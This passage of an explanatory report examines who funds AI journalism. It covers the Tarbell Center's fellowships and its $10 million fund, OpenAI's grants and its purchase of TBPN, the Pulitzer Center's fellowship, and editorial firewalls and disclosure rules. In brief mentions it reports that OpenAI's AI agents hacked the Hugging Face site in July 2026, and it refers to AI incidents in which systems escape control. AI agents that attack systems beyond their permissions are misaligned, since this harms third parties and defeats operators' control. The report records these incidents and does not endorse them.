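The critics' full argument has to be pieced together from these articles and two hostile newsletters from 2026. They argue that a newsroom accepts a reporter it does not have to pay, with funding tied to coverage of AI. They say the center picks people who share its donors' outlook, and that readers never learn who paid. The center's defenders have good answers to some of these points.

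According to Tani, accelerationists and their allies see the fellows as free labour that newsrooms repay with slanted coverage. The newsrooms reply that their own editors direct the fellows. This is a substantial answer, because those editors can reject a pitch, demand more evidence or drop a story. But it does not refute the Examiner's related point that the money amplifies coverage, however strictly editors judge each article.

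The center's influence over the choice of subject is harder to dispute, since it exists to support AI journalism. Crosson's promise not to direct assignments or angles applies only once a newsroom has accepted a reporter for the AI beat. The center has to argue that AI deserves the attention, and many editors agree. Tani had doubts about the fellowship, but he wrote that OpenAI had become one of the world's most important companies and deserved strong scrutiny.

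The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* went further and argued that a funder who chooses which pitches to pay for exercises editorial power before the stories are written. That criticism fits the center's reporting grants better than its fellowships, because fellows pitch their stories to an editor at the host newsroom. The Dossier's headline figure, an average of more than $7,600 per article, also concerns the grants. The newsletter describes this as money paid to journalists, but the grants can cover any reporting cost, not just a writer's fee.

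The most serious objection concerns the choice of fellows. Crosson said there was a strict firewall between the center's funding and the fellows' work, but the commentator Stephen Downes responded that the center had already used its influence when it selected them. In *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, published by amuse on X, Alexander Muse calls this "selection power". Muse imagines a rich patron who never tells painters what to paint but commissions only those who already paint what the patron likes. The galleries fill up with one kind of picture, and nobody can trace it to an instruction.

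The critics' best evidence for this is the recruitment notice for the 2025 class, in which the center asked for people worried about AI's risks. People who answer such a notice are likely to lean towards the donors' view, even if the center then judges them only on their journalism, as it later promised to do.

The center can point out that host newsrooms interview the candidates themselves and are free to reject them. In *The case for journalism on AI*, the center's staff wrote that good journalism "leads with questions rather than answers" and suggested that people who only want to promote a particular solution might not suit the profession. The staff also wrote that they did not believe any group had "a monopoly on important perspectives".

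Muse tested the center by applying for a grant as a writer who regards AI as an industrial revolution. He predicted that it would refuse and said a refusal would show that it was buying a viewpoint. A refusal would show very little, because grant programmes turn down applicants for many reasons, and most ask what a writer has published and plans to write. A fairer test would compare the views of all applicants with those of the winners, and then the winners' articles with those of other reporters on the same beat.

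The subpoena story allows a rough version of the second comparison. Goldman, working for Fortune, reported the same accusations and included Kwon's defence. The fellow at NBC News attributed the charge of intimidation to the nonprofits and included OpenAI's suspicion about Musk. The coverage gives no clear sign that the center's money changed how a reporter handled the dispute. But one story is not enough to rule out such an effect across the programme, and a shared outlook could still affect which subjects fellows pursue over a year.

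The NBC case most strongly supports the critics' complaint that readers were not told about the funder. The center could fairly answer that it names its donors on its website. The Dossier acknowledged that work supported by the center's grants carries a disclosure line, but objected that most readers scroll past it and have never heard of the center. Naming only the center would not have told NBC's readers about the Future of Life Institute.

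This problem will recur, because the center's largest donor also funds many of the groups that AI reporters write about. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows working on AI in Senate offices. Muse goes too far in claiming that a journalist, a congressional aide and a think-tank expert with the same funder amount to "one voice speaking through three microphones", since people with a common funder can disagree. But a Tarbell fellow who quotes such an expert about the aide's bill has at least two connections to disclose that a note about the reporter's salary would not cover.

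## January to September 2026: what AI companies and other funders spent on news

OpenAI, whose complaint about one reporter's funding set off the 2025 dispute, is itself a large funder of journalism. In 2026 it bought a talk show and renewed its grants for local news. Most of its grants help news organisations use AI, whereas the Tarbell Center pays them to report on AI.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

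On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live show that covers technology companies in the style of a sports broadcast. The entrepreneurs Jordi Hays and John Coogan host it for three hours each weekday, and their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies did not disclose the price, but the Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*. That would be at least ten times the Tarbell Center's $10 million pledge.

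OpenAI is closing the advertising side of TBPN, the tech talk show it acquired, so it was not after the show's income. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) gives expected advertising revenue of $5 million for 2025 and $15 million for 2026, while TheWrap describes a $30 million business. TheWrap connected the purchase to the public's poor opinion of AI, as did Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

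OpenAI (2026) promised in its announcement that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the purchase agreement protected this. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, also looked forward to using the hosts' marketing talent outside the show. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs and a veteran Democratic political operative.

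The hosts now answer to the executive who handles OpenAI's public affairs, and without advertisers they depend on OpenAI for money. Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because they were live. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent. That gives OpenAI a reason not to interfere with the hosts for as long as it thinks their independence is useful.

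The loss to journalism is probably small. Hays and Coogan don't call themselves reporters, and they have suggested that companies offering them exclusives go to The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times or Bloomberg instead. Axios raised a more practical concern, which is whether executives from rival companies would still appear on TBPN. The ownership is also easy to disclose, because viewers only need to know that OpenAI owns TBPN and don't need a list of donors.

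### Grants and credits for local newsrooms

OpenAI often funds local newsrooms through nonprofits such as the American Journalism Project, which supports more than 50 nonprofit local news organisations. In 2023 OpenAI gave the project $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits, which helped start a studio for building AI tools. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed the arrangement for two years with another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*.

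The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) describes the studio's work so far. The newsroom Centro de Periodismo Investigativo developed a way to translate articles with a language model and human review. Boyle Heights Beat later used this method to publish urgent information during the Los Angeles fires. AJP says the newsroom could not have produced that information so quickly on its own. Four newsrooms used AI in their fundraising and saw end-of-year donations rise by 30%. AJP does not compare them with newsrooms that raised money without AI, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

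The Lenfest Institute, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, runs a programme that places AI engineers in newsrooms. When it began in October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each committed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits, as Deck reported. Each newsroom received $500,000 to employ an engineer for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*. The agreement did not let the companies train their models on the newsrooms' articles. The institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* lists 11 members, including ProPublica, Boston Globe Media and The Seattle Times.

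In September 2026 OpenAI committed $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to the next round, twice what it put into the first. Abu-Fadel reported that Microsoft had not decided whether to continue after its current funding ends in 2027. Lenfest says it will not fund newsrooms that mainly want AI to replace human reporting and writing.

Product credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. A newsroom cannot pay a reporter with them, but they can save it money. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500, and its technology chief said he would rather do such work with credits than "on my own dime". When the credits run out, a newsroom has to pay to keep using the tools it has built or find another supplier.

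On 8 September 2026, OpenAI also announced more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools, the Newmark school in New York and Medill at Northwestern University (OpenAI, 2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the company's affiliated nonprofit, attaches fewer conditions. It gave $40.5 million to 208 US community organisations in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 recipients of another $50 million on 1 October 2026. That round prioritises local journalism, the arts and community services. The grants are unrestricted, so a newsroom could in principle spend the money on a reporter who investigates OpenAI. Recipients may use any company's AI products or none.

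### Paying for AI tools and paying for AI coverage

Suppose Northgate AI, the invented company from the earlier example, pays the Harbor Daily to hire an engineer and gives it a year of free software. The engineer makes the paper's archives searchable and does not work on the story about Northgate's tests. But the publisher wants Northgate to renew the grant, and the archive search now runs on Northgate's software. A hostile article could cost the paper money, whoever writes it.

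The Alder Fund's money creates a conflict tied more directly to particular articles. It pays the salary of the reporter who covers AI, so the editor knows whose articles need a notice. Northgate's money affects the paper's whole relationship with the company, so the paper should put a notice under every article about Northgate, including those by reporters who don't know about the grant.

Newsrooms don't always disclose funding from an AI company when they cover that company. Under a three-year deal announced in January 2025, OpenAI pays for Axios to start 13 local newsletters and gives its staff credits for OpenAI's software. In return, Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free published articles. CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) found that Axios does not mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI, unless an article is about media deals. Neither company would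 disclose the sum or say whether the deal prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, told CJR that the agreement was "silent" on an editorial firewall because both sides took Axios' independence for granted. He also said readers could decide for themselves whether the coverage was biased, but they can't judge that very well if most articles leave out the deal. OpenAI complained about much the same omission at NBC News, except that here OpenAI pays the outlet directly. Axios is responsible for disclosing the deal because it decides what to tell its readers.

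Axios' record gives some support to VandeHei's confidence. Axios has covered allegations that ChatGPT played a part in teenagers' suicides and closely followed OpenAI's court battle with Musk. Local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped fund newsletters have written about fights over data centers. The executive editor of Axios Local said the deal did not require reporters to use AI.

Publishers want AI companies to pay for the journalism used to train their models, and some, including The New York Times, have sued OpenAI. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition of journalism organisations, argued that a newsroom that makes its own deal helps only itself. A firewall around a publisher's reporters would not help with this conflict, because it concerns the publisher's commercial interests.

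Werdmuller (2026), a former participant in the Lenfest programme, gives a more favourable account in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*. Werdmuller recalls hiring two AI fellows as ProPublica's senior director of technology and never feeling any need to be less careful about AI. The testimony is more credible because Werdmuller no longer works at ProPublica and is not an AI enthusiast. However, it concerns how ProPublica used AI, not how it covered OpenAI.

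### Richard Tofel's argument about OpenAI's money

Richard Tofel once ran the business side of ProPublica and now writes a newsletter about the news business. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, published on 14 October 2026, he called OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism (Tofel, 2026). By his count, OpenAI had distributed $25 million in cash to US newsrooms over the previous few years through AJP, Lenfest and the People-First AI Fund, many times what Microsoft or Google had given. That total excluded several large one-off gifts. Anthropic, he wrote, had "not yet joined this party". Tofel disclosed that he occasionally consults for AJP and Lenfest.

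The announced grants to AJP and Lenfest total $17.5 million in cash. If Tofel's $25 million includes them in full, about $7.5 million of it came from the People-First AI Fund, and some of the $25 million has yet to reach newsrooms because the latest grants run for years.

Tofel opposes refusing the money. He argues that vetting donors makes people doubt whether a newsroom can fairly cover the ones it rejects, and makes it seem to endorse the ones it accepts. He would have accepted a gift from the Koch family's political network while at ProPublica, and he has often seen editors resist pressure from funders. He also thinks newsrooms should be more inventive with AI.

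He worries that recipients will forget whom they are dealing with. He writes that OpenAI almost certainly sees the grants partly as marketing and may hope they will soften demands for regulation or taxes. The company could also stop giving at any time, as Facebook did after years of funding news. Meanwhile, AI companies are fighting publishers in court over the right to use the publishers' work.

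The sums matter far more to newsrooms than to OpenAI. The $25 million is about 0.02% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in a single funding round in spring 2026. Tofel's own comparison is less exact. He writes that OpenAI spent roughly as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest. If he means spending by Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, he has merged the company with its president. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back the group, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says no outside political group speaks for it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane was among those who advised on setting the group up. (The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer.)

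Tofel asks newsrooms that take OpenAI's money to spend a comparable amount on holding AI companies to account. When they build something with the money, they should also name OpenAI as well as the nonprofit that passed it on. The second rule would suit the Tarbell Center's partners too.

### The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship

The Pulitzer Center also pays for reporting on AI, but has different donors and concerns. In September 2026, its AI Accountability Fellowship took on nine journalists from five continents for ten months. Each receives up to $25,000, for a total of at most $225,000. The fellows will investigate surveillance, data centers and other infrastructure, and the models governments use to make decisions. Their outlets include El Espectador in Colombia, The Wire in India and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain.

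The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) criticizes Big Tech for "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It presents the fellowship as support for journalism about AI's "real and current impact".

The first part of the complaint fits OpenAI's spending, although "capturing" is too strong a word for the evidence from Axios and ProPublica. The second part is harder to apply to the Tarbell Center. Many AI safety donors take the risk of extinction seriously, but they are not simply part of Big Tech, and some of the people they fund want to slow the companies down. The center has also paid for stories on AI's energy use, which would fit the Pulitzer Center's programme.

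The Pulitzer Center, whose donors include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Omidyar Network and Luminate, favours subjects that involve present harms over future ones. Each fellow must write a plan for getting the findings to affected communities and policymakers, and the center says earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil. Critics who object when the Tarbell Center's donors hope for policy changes could object to the Pulitzer Center's work for the same reason.

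| Funder | Recipient and date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Axios, from January 2025 | undisclosed, plus credits | start 13 local newsletters |
| OpenAI | TBPN, April 2026 | reportedly low hundreds of millions of dollars | own a technology talk show |
| OpenAI | AJP, July 2026 | $5 million and $3 million in credits | build AI tools for local newsrooms |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute, September 2026 | $5 million and $5 million in credits | place AI engineers in newsrooms |
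| OpenAI Foundation | 163 nonprofits, including newsrooms, October 2026 | $50 million | help communities explore AI |
| Pulitzer Center | nine journalists, September 2026 | up to $225,000 | investigate AI's effects |
| Tarbell Center | newsrooms and media ventures, pledged October 2026 | at least $10 million by the end of 2027 | report on AI |

OpenAI's July and September commitments to AJP and Lenfest add up to $10 million in cash, the same as the Tarbell Center's pledge. On these figures, neither side of the argument over AI dominates news funding. But the totals do not measure influence, because a $25,000 grant for an investigation may affect what readers learn about AI more than a much larger grant for searching archives.

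### Why AI safety donors expected more money

*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the center's largest donor, directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. By September 2026 it was on course to give $2 billion that year. Most of the $7 billion it has given since 2011 came from Moskovitz and Tuna, but it expected new donors who had grown rich from AI.

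Much of that wealth was in shares of private companies, which are hard to sell, so an employee could own millions of dollars' worth and have little cash to give away. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shareholders can sell their shares to the public or donate them to a charity to sell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that listings could flood nonprofits with money because Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged a large part of their shares to charity.

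Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, it would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded the figure to $40 billion in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving.

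The estimate covers every cause, from vaccines to the arts, and includes no separate figure for journalism. Berger had "basically no idea" what Coefficient Giving's future would look like, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. The total also depends on share prices and on how quickly people give.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so some donations could begin soon. OpenAI was considering listing in 2027, according to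 a Bloomberg report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in August.

This prospect creates a conflict of interest for AI's watchdogs. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. The example is Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving when it helped OpenAI analyse how its agents had hacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026. But the grant came before either company listed, and Coefficient Giving's money so far has come mostly from a Facebook fortune, so Stan's argument applies better to future funding than to Redwood's.

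The Tarbell Center's difficulty would be with Anthropic. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and told Berger that some people see it as the "Anthropic Foundation", a label Berger rejected. Donors who sell their shares would no longer profit from favourable coverage of Anthropic, but they might still work there or feel loyal to the company.

Tofel worries less about gifts from individuals than about corporate grants because he expects the individual gifts to come from many people with varied motives. His reasoning holds if Anthropic's staff choose their own causes, but if they give through Coefficient Giving, one institution will decide which journalism nonprofits to support.

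## October 2026: the $10 million fund and its first two grants

The Tarbell Center announced its fund about six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, without waiting for the donations that the listing may bring. Roush named no donor for the fund when reporting the announcement. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of the center's recorded funding, so it probably pays for most of this fund too.

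Ten million dollars is a large sum for an organisation of this size. It is more than the extra $6.4 million the center had sought for all its work in 2026, and equals 38% of the funding Manifund's database lists for the center since 2022.

### Terms and eligibility

The center aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Newsrooms and media ventures can apply until 11 December 2026. An existing outlet can use the money for a new reporting team, an investigative unit or a section devoted to one subject. The center will also fund new media companies and series. Its notice refers to "this round", which suggests that the center plans more.

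Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of Semafor's report. The center may also give several million dollars to selected projects. It is especially interested in investigative teams and AI verticals at national outlets. Local papers can apply too, but OpenAI's grants through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute suit them better.

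At the salaries the center pays its fellows, the low end of the range ($50,000) would employ one reporter for eight months at most, while the high end ($500,000) would employ four to six reporters for a year.

Roush lists the subjects the center wants and the organisations that can apply, but not who judges the applications or what the judges look for. Fellowship applicants, by contrast, know in advance that they face a work test and two sets of interviews. The first two grants don't reveal much about the process either. The center announced them along with the call for applications, so it must have chosen both recipients before the open round produced any candidates.

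### The eight priority subjects

The center named eight priority subjects for the fund. Four months earlier it had named six for its reporting grants, which Roush also listed.

| Reporting grants, June 2026 | Institutional grants, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| accountability reporting on frontier AI companies | the same |
| AI policy and politics | AI policy in the US, UK and EU; investigations into lobbying and campaign financing |
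| AI explainers and analysis | foundational explainers and analysis |
| AI's effects on labour | AI's impact on labour markets |
| AI developments in China | the same |
| AI in government and militaries | not listed |
| not listed | incident reporting |
| not listed | AI's transformative potential |

Incident reporting presumably means covering cases in which AI systems cause harm or escape control. The center argued in its 2025 appeal on Manifund that journalists should recognise early accidents as warnings, and it is now offering newsrooms money to look for such accidents. Reporters have had plenty to cover since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

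The phrase "AI's transformative potential" contains more of an assumption, and sceptics of large language models could fairly complain that the center has built its own view into the heading. But an applicant could propose to test that view, or to report on the medical advances that accelerationists hope for.

The list omits some present harms, including AI's energy use and the deepfakes, biased algorithms and scams that the center mentioned at the start of its appeal on Every.org. An editor could fit them under accountability or policy, but would probably find it harder to win a grant for a team covering deepfakes in schools than for one covering lobbying.

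Roush describes the lobbying priority as covering lobbying and campaign finance in general, while Abu-Fadel describes it as scrutiny of how frontier AI companies and "aligned political groups" influence US politics and regulation. Under Abu-Fadel's narrower description, a reporter would investigate Leading the Future, the group that OpenAI's president backs, but might never look at the Horizon Institute, which has used Coefficient Giving's money to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices. The center says recipients make all their own editorial decisions, so a newsroom could investigate both. A grant to a team that planned to examine the AI safety movement's own lobbying would be good evidence that the center intends the broader priority.

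### Why the center wants to fund newsrooms

Crosson told Semafor that "having resources at newsrooms is an important part of ensuring strong coverage". Crosson also said the fund would let the center support a wider range of perspectives.

The first reason follows from the center's earlier argument that few newsrooms can afford long investigations. A fellow gives a newsroom one more reporter for nine months, and a reporting grant pays for one project. Neither provides a second reporter, an editor who knows the subject or a lawyer to check a risky story. A grant of several hundred thousand dollars could pay for these and keep a team on the same subject long enough to develop sources.

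The second reason is more debatable. A newsroom with an institutional grant can hire whomever it likes, including a sceptic or an accelerationist, which partly answers the objection that the center picks fellows who share its donors' outlook. But the center still picks the newsrooms and projects, and it can turn down a proposal whose premise it doubts.

The first two grants went to recipients with existing ties to the Tarbell Center. The center lists NPR among the partner newsrooms for its fellowship, and Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with the center through his technology newsletter, Platformer. Funders that want to start quickly often turn to organisations they trust, and two grants are too few to show a pattern. The recipients of the open round will be a better test of Crosson's claim.

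### How "Machine Gods" came about

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton became known as a pair through "Hard Fork", a technology podcast at The New York Times. They pitched it in 2021, expecting to cover attempts to rebuild the internet with cryptocurrency technology. The crypto boom was fading by the time the show launched in autumn 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and AI soon became the show's main subject.

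In February 2023 Roose wrote about a long and disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Newton credits that article with bringing discussions of AI safety into the mainstream, though he admits it also drew ridicule. The hosts regularly interviewed executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked how they planned to build their systems safely.

The hosts had shown an interest in AI risk for more than three years before the grant, so it is hard to argue that the grant bought their interest. Their record is still consistent with a subtler criticism, that the center looks for journalists who already take the risk seriously and helps them reach more people.

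Roose and Newton left the Times in 2026 to start a company, Machine Gods Media. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that NPR approached them that summer, shortly after Nadine Zylstra became its chief content officer. Roose and Newton also talked to other potential partners. Newton said one attraction was that radio would bring the show to people who make and influence policy in Washington. The center would value that audience too, since it wants its publication, Transformer, to reach decision-makers in government.

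NPR distributes the show, sells its advertising, and plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. Roose and Newton each own half of the company. In the column *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*, NPR's public editor, McBride (2026), stresses how unusual the arrangement is. But commercial podcasters have made similar deals, and Flynn and Fischer compare this one to those Alex Cooper and Megyn Kelly signed with the broadcaster SiriusXM. Zylstra wants NPR to make more deals like this and is willing to let creators keep their intellectual property.

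The hosts of "Machine Gods" own the company that makes it, so the $480,000 presumably goes to that company and only the $250,000 goes to NPR. If so, the center's largest grant so far supports a start-up owned by two journalists rather than a public radio network. The fund's terms allow this, since they cover new media ventures. The ownership is easy to miss because Tani calls the show NPR's new video podcast, Abu-Fadel describes both grants as going to NPR projects, and NPR (2026) announced the show as a "major programming acquisition".

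### What the show promises and what the money covers

"Machine Gods" launched in the week of 19 October 2026. It comes out on Wednesdays and Fridays, with one episode for interviews and the other for news and analysis. The hosts designed it mainly for YouTube, and it is free to watch or listen to.

In the first episode, the hosts discussed misbehaving AI agents, the government's response, and a "sloppelganger", apparently an AI-made imitation, that was taking sales from Roose's new book on Amazon. For the second, they invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. The center's priorities include AI incidents and the conduct of frontier AI companies, but these were also among the biggest technology stories of the autumn, so the hosts would very likely have chosen them without the grant.

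In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism". They expect neither certain disaster nor the utopia that some of the industry's boosters promise, and they think people's choices over the next few years will decide the outcome. They criticise journalists who ask only what is bad about a new technology and never "what could go right?" They argue that coverage offering nothing but panic leaves people feeling helpless. They intend to say when they are worried, excited or unsure what to think.

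The hosts enjoy building things with AI tools and marvel at software that can solve decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon, so the show isn't a campaign against AI. But they are closer to some camps than others, and write that the people warning about catastrophic risks "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". An AI safety donor could be comfortable with the show even though its hosts refuse to call themselves doomers.

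Neither Roush nor Tani breaks down the $480,000 or says how long it has to last. Over a year of two episodes a week, it would come to about $4,600 an episode. By September, the company had hired an executive producer and a senior producer and planned to hire more people. It has also leased an office and built a set. If the two hosts and the two producers each earned $135,000, the most the center pays a senior fellow, their salaries alone would come to $540,000 a year.

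So the grant is unlikely to cover the show's costs for a year, and Roose and Newton need other income. Some will come from the advertising that NPR sells. They also say they have raised the money they need for a show that "doesn't skimp on production value". If they still own the whole company, as they did in September, whoever provided that money did not get a stake in the company in return.

The center's influence depends partly on how much of the budget it provides. A company that gets much of its first-year funding from one source has a strong reason to want a second grant. That reason would weaken if the show built a big enough audience to support itself with advertising.

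### The grant to NPR's Power and Influence team

NPR will use its $250,000 to expand the team's coverage of how AI interacts with politics, money and power, according to Tani. This closely fits the priority on lobbying and campaign finance. The money goes to an existing NPR team, with NPR's editors in charge.

At the Tarbell Center's 2027–28 fellowship salaries, NPR's $250,000 grant would pay two reporters at the top rate for a year, or three at the lowest. NPR would also have to pay for benefits, travel and editing, so two is the more realistic guess. If the grant has to last two years, it would pay for about one reporter. The Pulitzer Center is spending slightly less on nine journalists, but most of its fellows work for outlets in countries where reporting costs less.

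NPR has good reason to welcome the money, because Congress cancelled federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025, which hurt the local stations that pay NPR for its programmes. NPR is still looking for new shows, and Zylstra described it as "a buyer in the marketplace". It can seek grants for reporting while also spending on programmes that could bring in younger listeners and more advertising.

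If NPR spends the grant on new reporters, listeners will get more coverage of AI without losing coverage of anything else. If it moves existing reporters onto AI, they will have less time to cover other powerful interests, such as drug companies or banks. Either way, the center's money makes AI a larger part of the team's coverage, even if nobody at the center ever suggests a story.

### The center's earlier $400,000

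Abu-Fadel contrasts the new fund with about $400,000 that the center committed over the previous four years, "largely through programs for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects". That figure can't include the Tarbell Fellowship, even though the fellowship is the center's main programme for early-career journalists. The 2025 class had 16 fellows, and the center advertised a stipend of up to $50,000 for each. Eight stipends at the maximum would total $400,000.

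The figure most likely covers reporting grants alone. In the same passage, Abu-Fadel says that the earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, the range the center offered for reporting grants in June 2026. The number of projects is also consistent with this, since the center had funded more than 25 by September 2025, and 25 grants at that year's usual maximum of $15,000 would cost $375,000.

In its 2025 appeal, the center put its spending on reporting grants at about $400,000 for that year alone and planned to spend $800,000 in 2026. If it spent both sums, the total would be at least $1.2 million. Either the $400,000 leaves out some of the later grants, or the center spent much less than it planned.

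The new fund is 25 times the $400,000, but the center's total support for journalism has not necessarily grown 25-fold, because it has spent much more on fellows' pay than on reporting grants. Individual grants are easier to compare. The $480,000 for "Machine Gods" is 24 times the largest reporting grant the center offered four months earlier.

### What remains of the fund

The first two grants total $730,000, about 7% of the pledge, which leaves at least $9.27 million. If later grants averaged the same $365,000, the center could make about 25 more. A single $3 million grant would use almost a third of the remaining money.

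The remaining money could pay for 77 to 123 reporters for a year at the rates the center pays its early-career fellows. The actual number will be lower, because the money also has to pay for editors, producers and equipment. Even so, it could fund several times as many journalists covering AI as the 20 fellows the center planned for 2026.

The center has little time to choose grants carefully. Applications close less than 13 months before the end of 2027, and its 12 staff also run the fellowship, the reporting grants, the residencies and Transformer. Large grants would be quicker to award, but they would concentrate the money in a few newsrooms and make it harder to support the wider range of perspectives Crosson promised. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no further grants from the fund, as expected while the first open round is still taking applications.

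## Since October 2026: whether the safeguards protect editorial independence

The Tarbell Center described its safeguards to Semafor when it announced the fund. Three days later Abu-Fadel wrote that the center's ties to the AI safety movement raise questions about how it separates its own interests from the journalism it supports. The safeguards are a good response to the fear that a donor or the center will interfere with a story, but they do much less to limit the influence of money on which subjects newsrooms cover, who covers them and what an editor decides not to cover.

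### The four safeguards

Crosson told Semafor that the center has two firewalls, one between its donors and its work, and another between the center and the news organisations it pays. The center also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive.

| Safeguard | Who has to keep it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Donor firewall | donors and the center | hard to check, because their conversations are private |
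| Newsroom firewall | the center | a reporter or editor could reveal a breach |
| Naming donors above $10,000 | the center | compare its list with the grants that donors publish |
| Disclosure by newsrooms | the newsrooms, at the center's request | read the article or listen to the show |

The center has promised to keep the firewalls and publish the donor list, but it only asks newsrooms to disclose the funding, a request NBC News did not follow at first in 2025. The announcement of the new fund is firmer about editorial control. According to Roush, decisions stay "entirely with the recipient newsroom", and grantees keep "complete autonomy over their reporting". Roush does not mention any requirement to tell the audience about the grant.

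Grant agreements could make these promises binding, but Abu-Fadel and Roush do not mention such a clause, an outside auditor or anywhere to send a complaint. For now, the main penalty for breaking a promise is embarrassment. That is a real penalty for an organisation whose partners are newsrooms, because an editor who received an improper request from the center could report on it, and so could the editor's competitors.

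"Complete autonomy" could also be more precise. Retraction Watch follows a policy that includes a promise to cede "no right of review or influence of editorial content". Under that wording, a funder may not read a draft, even if it doesn't want to change anything. A newsroom that takes the center's money could ask for the same wording in its agreement.

Policies of this kind bind the newsrooms that adopt them but cannot govern how a funder chooses whom to pay, and the center is a funder as well as a grant recipient. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* reports that Poynter, a US institute that trains journalists, has produced a free toolkit to help funders anticipate and manage conflicts of interest. The center's critics have lacked guidance aimed at funders, though this toolkit is also voluntary.

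### Whether the $10,000 threshold is too high

Other organisations name much smaller donors. The magazine Dirt promises in its *Editorial Policies* to identify everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom, set the threshold at $250 in its *Gift Acceptance Policy*.

The difference matters little for the Tarbell Center, because nearly all its money comes from large gifts. Five of the 11 funders in Manifund's database gave more than $10,000 and supplied 99.9% of the total. A threshold of $5,000 would have added three people, who gave $27,500 between them. The database cannot include gifts that nobody has made public, so it does not prove that the center's own list is complete. But the biggest donors publish their grants, so a reporter who doubts the list can check it against those.

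The size of a gift is also a poor guide to whether readers need to know about it. Several of the center's journalists had interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI testing company and recommended a gift of exactly $10,000. The rule for donors above $10,000 would not have required the center to name him. Readers of those interviews would still want to know about the gift, more than they would want the name of a larger donor who never appears in the news.

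The Center for Public Integrity had a rule that whenever a story mentioned one of its funders, it disclosed the funding relationship. Under that rule, the NBC News story would have disclosed the Future of Life Institute's funding of the Tarbell Center, if NBC had applied the rule to Tarbell's donors as well as its own.

### Interference with a story

Suppose a safety group tells the Alder Fund, the invented donor from the earlier example, that the Harbor Daily is about to publish an unflattering article. Someone at the fund calls the journalism nonprofit, and someone there asks the editor to soften the piece. The call breaks the donor firewall, and the request breaks the newsroom firewall. The editor can refuse and point to a written rule. Firewalls are designed for cases like this and probably work well in them, because everyone involved can recognise the breach.

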